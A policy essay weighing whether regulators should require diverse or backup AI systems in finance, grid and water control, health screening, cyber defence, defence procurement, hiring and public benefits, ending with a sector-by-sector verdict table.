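Finance has better data on AI use than most sectors. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey of 196 firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the survey found that 86% of the firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Different firms answered each time, so the comparison is rough.

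Few firms let AI act alone. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Danielsson, an economist who studies financial crises, writes in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that people mostly still approve decisions, but firms are moving towards having them only supervise.

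Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate most important, up from 35% in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the three largest suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud relationships that firms reported, 44% of those for models and 33% of those for data. A rule that only required a second model developer would therefore not address cloud services, where the top three's share was largest.

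Supervisors also worry that separate systems will make the same trades at the same time. In the speech *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence and digital finance*, Zhang (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements warned that similar models, data or decision rules can lead institutions to respond to a shock in the same way. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms could take correlated positions and make a market shock worse. Participants in a workshop held by Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, thought that training language models on similar data made correlated failures more likely.

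Suppose ten funds each sell $2 billion of the same bonds whenever their model signals danger, which happens on 1% of days. Buyers can absorb $5 billion of sales a day, and each further billion lowers the price by 1%. If the ten models are independent, three or more funds sell on the same day about once in 35 years, and the price usually falls by 1%. If the funds share a model, each still sells on 1% of days, but all ten sell together two or three times a year, and the price falls by 15% each time.

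A standby wouldn't prevent this, because the funds would still trade on the shared model every day. Requiring each fund to get agreement from two models wouldn't either, if all the funds chose the same two. Dividing the funds evenly between two independent models would help. The price would then fall by 5% about five times a year, and by 15% only once in 40 years.

No one knows how large this danger is in real markets. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the EU body that monitors financial stability, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) judged that similar models add to four of the five main sources of systemic risk, but they did not estimate by how much. The FSB, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned that limited data make it hard to monitor supplier dependence and market correlations.

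A supervisor who required a mix of AI systems might reduce runs but make the market harder to understand. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulations in which agents that learned by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to extreme bank runs. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

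Cecchetti and colleagues' main proposals include changes to capital and liquidity requirements and stronger circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. A diversity rule isn't among them. Circuit breakers work whatever caused the sales, so nobody has to measure how similar the models are.

There is a good argument for using one shared system to detect fraud. Suppose criminals carry out 100 thefts a day with a new trick, and a detector needs 50 confirmed cases to recognise it. A system that all banks share has enough cases after half a day. If the banks are divided evenly among five systems that don't share data, each system needs two and a half days. By then the criminals have carried out 250 thefts instead of 50.

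An outage of that shared system is less serious than it sounds, because a bank can fall back on something much simpler. If a bank handles £1 billion of payments a day and 0.1% of that is usually attempted fraud, letting every payment through would cost it at most £1 million a day at that rate. Fraudsters would soon notice and try more, so the bank needs some filter, but even fixed rules, such as blocking large payments to new recipients, would be far better than stopping all payments.

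### What financial rules already require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms' use of outside technology. Some vendors present it as a diversity requirement. *Holistic multi-vendor strategy*, a page from the consultancy Advisense, calls a multi-vendor strategy a required part of a firm's risk management.

The text of the law doesn't support this. Under the EU's *Article 6 ICT risk management framework* (2022), firms "may" define a multi-vendor strategy. Even the wording Advisense quotes requires one only "if applicable". The strategy is just a document that shows which suppliers a firm depends on and explains why it chose that mix, so a firm could write one and keep a single supplier.

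DORA imposes several duties that would make a second system easier to use. The EU's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires a firm to have an exit strategy for technology that supports a critical function, identify alternatives, and test its exit plans. The firm must also keep a register of its technology contracts and give it to supervisors on request. The EU's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) requires firms to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace and to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers, but it doesn't require them to adopt those alternatives.

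Lawmakers considered the stricter approach of capping firms' exposure to a supplier and rejected it. They wrote in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs attached to the law, that caps were "not considered appropriate" at this stage because they might restrict business and the freedom to make contracts.

The EU also oversees the most critical suppliers directly. Officials can inspect them, fine those that refuse to cooperate, and recommend changes, which can include opposing particular contracts. This gives supervisors some power over concentration without setting a fixed limit on it.

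The UK's critical third parties regime also applies to suppliers. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. OpenAI and Anthropic are not designated, though their models often run on the designated companies' clouds.

Both regimes mainly address the risk of losing a supplier. Two banks with unconnected suppliers could satisfy every DORA rule on concentration and still use models that reject the same good borrowers.

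### Power and water

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that failures at utilities matter more than failures at banks. A faulty model at a bank might send somebody a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility might cut off power or water. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a mild bank failure against a severe utility failure. But Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a grid failure could also paralyse digital payments and trading.

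Utilities use AI for tasks with different risks. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* mentions balancing electricity loads and spotting unusual behaviour on the grid. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* describes uses in critical infrastructure that range from dashboards to real-time load management. An operator loses some information when a dashboard fails, but customers may lose power before an operator can react if the failed system adjusts equipment by itself. These descriptions don't show how many utilities let AI adjust equipment by itself, so the evidence on current exposure is thin.

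Electricity meets the speed test more clearly than almost any other use. The April 2025 blackout, which was unrelated to AI, spread across Spain and Portugal within seconds, and restoring Spain's transmission grid took more than 15 hours.

Grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of any single large power station or line, but a shared AI system can undermine that planning. Suppose an operator keeps 1.5 gigawatts in reserve, enough to replace its largest power station. Forty wind and battery sites, each supplying 0.1 gigawatts, install the same AI controller. The reserve can easily cover the failure of one site, but a fault that shuts down all 40 removes 4 gigawatts, nearly three times the reserve. The operator could require diversity by limiting each controller to 15 sites, the most that its reserve can replace.

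Pendleton and colleagues also note that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A standby AI in a distant data centre may therefore be unavailable during the blackout it is meant for. A grid's fallback has to run on site with its own power supply, preferably without AI.

Water systems usually give operators more time. Storage tanks can supply customers for hours or longer, and staff can often run pumps and valves by hand. However, Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. A water company that could manage without AI today may not be able to in ten years, even if its equipment hasn't changed.

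The main argument against a requirement here is its effect on small utilities. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, discusses the problem of unequal resources among infrastructure operators. If a water company with 5,000 customers spent $300,000 on validating a second system, that would be $60 per customer. The company would probably be safer if it spent the money on one well-maintained system and staff who can operate the pumps without AI.

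### Health

US regulators had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI by 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. An outage of one of these devices is inconvenient but usually manageable, because radiologists can read the urgent scans first.

Shared errors are more dangerous because individual hospitals may be unable to detect them. Suppose 50 breast-screening clinics each miss about 20 cancers in a normal year, and an update to the AI they share causes another 120 missed cancers across the country. Each clinic would miss two or three more, which is less than the usual random variation of four or five from year to year. The national total would rise from 1,000 to 1,120, an increase almost four times the usual random variation. National monitoring would therefore detect the problem, but slowly, because many missed cancers only come to light a year or more later.

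Many European breast-screening programmes already have a kind of diversity requirement, because two radiologists read each mammogram. AI is starting to change this. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system scored each mammogram, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists. Screening detected 29% more cancers in that group, with 44% less reading work.

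This is good evidence for using one AI system together with people, but it doesn't show what would happen if a second AI system replaced the remaining radiologist. Leading models share many of their mistakes, so a health service that made that change would still have two readers, but they could be less independent of each other.

An independent check can also come from software that works in a completely different way. Radiotherapy departments routinely use a separate program to recalculate the dose in a treatment plan. Physics determines the dose a plan delivers, regardless of what either program learned from past patients. No formula gives the correct reading of a scan, so the independent check has to come from a person, a later test or a model with different training data.

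For rare diseases, a second AI system may make care worse. If only 1,000 scans of a disease exist, two developers who each train on 500 may both produce weaker systems than one developer with all 1,000. If both train on the full set, their systems share its gaps. Hospitals would do better to pool the scans, build one system and have specialists review its uncertain cases.

### Cyber defence

Security software is unusual because attackers are searching for its weaknesses. If thousands of companies use the same AI to detect attacks, an attacker who finds one way past it can use that method against all of them. In the 2026 UK survey, 57% of respondents rated the risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to reach that level within one to three years.

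People can't take over most of the work of detecting cyberattacks, because an attack can spread in minutes and security software examines far more events than staff could read. Several companies sell competing products, so a second system isn't hard to find. Attacks also harm people who had no say in which software was used, such as patients whose records a hospital loses.

The benefit of a second detector depends on how often the attacker can practise. Suppose each version of an attack has a 10% chance of getting past one detector and a 1% chance of getting past two independent ones. An attacker who buys both products can test versions in private until one works. With 20 versions, the chance that at least one works is 88% against a single detector and 18% against two. With 100 versions, the chance against two detectors rises to 63%. AI makes new versions easier to produce, so the benefit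 of a second detector may shrink over time.

Installing two security products on every computer gives attackers a second target, because security software has deep access to the machines it protects. The two products can also interfere with each other. An organisation can instead use different products for different layers, such as one to filter email and another to watch its servers. An attacker then has to get past both, and neither product can crash every machine.

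A small organisation is often safer with one product that it configures properly and keeps up to date. The sector is better protected by ensuring that critical operators do not all use the same product and that suppliers release updates in stages.

### Government and defence

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that an organisation can have several suppliers and still depend on one. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but its classified work came to rely on Anthropic's model, Claude.

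The department lost the model because of a disagreement over its permitted uses, not because Anthropic went bankrupt, had an outage or released a faulty update. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

A second supplier protects against this kind of failure only if its terms are different. If every leading developer had refused the same two uses, extra contracts would not have made those uses available. An open-weight model would have been safer in this respect, because a government that has a copy can keep running it even if the developer objects.

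Whether that protection is desirable depends on who should set the limits. An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding what its armed forces may do. But a company's refusal can be one of the few obstacles to abuse, and a ready replacement makes that refusal much less effective. People who distrust the government more than the developer may see the Pentagon's dependence as a useful check. Reliability calculations can't settle that political judgement.

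The usual incentive to prepare also seems not to have worked. The department had no replacement ready, even though it would have borne much of the loss from a sudden failure. It can correct this without a new law by requiring a tested alternative in its own contracts.

The department should be wary of running two models together in some uses. If two systems disagree about whether an approaching object is a missile, a commander may have only seconds to choose between them. A single system with known weaknesses that the crew has practised with for months may be safer than a pair that nobody has learned to interpret.

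### Hiring and public benefits

When employers share a screening system, the people it rejects repeatedly lose the most. The pymetrics data contained more of these repeated rejections than independent decisions would have produced. The harm is slow, but applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them, so they can't easily report a fault.

Requiring every employer to run two systems would be a poor remedy, because they might all choose the same two. Having people read some of the rejected applications would be cheaper. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, its AI rejects 420, and a recruiter reads a random 5% of those, or 21 applications. If every employer did this, someone rejected by AI for ten jobs would have a 40% chance of having at least one of those applications read by a recruiter, and someone rejected for 20 would have a 64% chance. The recruiters' decisions would also reveal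 good applicants whom the AI had rejected.

One shared and well-tested system can also be fairer than many private ones, because regulators can check it for discrimination more easily.

Public benefits are different because a claimant has nowhere else to apply. Someone whose claim is wrongly refused may go without food or rent money.

However, the best-known failures came from bad rules, which a second system would also have followed. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Instead of using a learned model, it took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The program assumed they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported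 no income, and calculated a debt. Two programs by different companies would have calculated the same debt if both had used this method.

Claimants needed someone with the authority to question the method before the government took their money. Another AI system could help by finding cases with odd results, but only if its instructions came from outside the department's rulebook.

### The EU AI Act

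The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act include hiring, access to public benefits, credit scoring, and safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. Many AI medical devices are also high-risk. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

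This wording allows redundancy but doesn't require it, and it doesn't mention diversity. A developer could satisfy it with a second copy of the same model. The duty also applies to each system separately, and the article doesn't limit how many hospitals or power companies may depend on one model.

The Act does require a double check in one situation. When an AI system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt.

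The Act also leaves out several uses where simultaneous failure could be serious. It doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. It doesn't list trading as high-risk, and it exempts fraud detection from its high-risk rules on credit scoring. It also doesn't count tools used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of infrastructure.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to most listed uses and from August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

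### A verdict for each sector

The table applies the five tests to each use. "Yes" always counts in favour of requiring a second AI system.

| Use | Worse if all fail at once? | Harm before repair? | Too much for people? | Independent systems exist? | Others bear the loss? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for outages | Partly | Require a standby, which can be simple |
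| Trading | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Unproven | Yes | No requirement yet |
| Grid control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including controls without AI | Yes | Require a fallback and limit shared controllers |
| Water | Yes | Often not | Often not | Yes, including manual control | Yes | Require manual operation |
| Reading scans | Partly | Yes, for unseen errors | Not the urgent scans | Unproven for AI | Yes | Require a human check, not a second AI |
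| Cyber defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for outages | Yes | Require variety across critical operators |
| Defence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if terms differ | Partly | Require a tested standby in contracts |
| Hiring | Partly | Yes | No | People can check | Yes | No second AI; sample the rejections |
| Benefits | Yes | Yes | No | Not against bad rules | Yes | No second AI; human review before harm |

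The case for a requirement is strongest in grid control, where a failure would do harm quickly and affect everybody, and where a limit based on the grid's reserve is easy to justify. The rule should apply only to AI that operates equipment, since the operator stays in charge when a forecast or dashboard fails. For water systems, regulators should require companies to practice running them by hand regularly. A company that can no longer do this should have to meet the stricter rule for grids.

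*Payments* justify a standby system because customers can't wait days for a repair and there are too many payments for staff to check. DORA's requirement that banks test their plans for leaving a supplier comes close to requiring a standby, but a move that takes several months won't keep cards working during an outage. Regulators should set a maximum time for switching to the standby and let banks use simple rules instead of a second AI.

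A requirement would be premature for *trading*. People still make most of the decisions, nobody has measured how similarly the models behave in a crisis, and circuit breakers offer some protection whatever causes the crisis. Supervisors should collect data now on which models influence large trades. If AI agents begin to execute a large share of these trades, limiting each model's share would make more sense than requiring every firm to use two models.

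In *cyber defence*, the rule should apply to the sector, not to each computer. A regulator could limit any one product to, say, half of a country's hospitals or power companies. This would limit the damage from a bad update, though it would help less against an attacker patient enough to defeat several products.

Defence departments should keep a second model approved and in occasional use on every classified network where AI does essential work. For weapons that must react within seconds, they should prioritise testing over variety.

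Hospitals mostly don't need a law requiring them to buy a second AI. A standby system helps where urgent work depends on AI, but unnoticed errors are the larger danger, and there is little evidence that a rival model would catch them. Regulators should keep a human reader or another independent check in screening programmes and count missed diagnoses nationally. Publicly funding a model trained on separate data is worth trying, and testing how often it fails on the same cases as the leading system would show whether a mandate could work later.

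The case for requiring a second AI system is weakest in hiring and benefits, although the people harmed there have the least power to protect themselves. Human review is feasible for both and addresses the harm more directly than a second system would. For benefits, a person outside the team that wrote the rules should check them before the system is used, and no office should stop a payment or demand money back until someone has reviewed the case.
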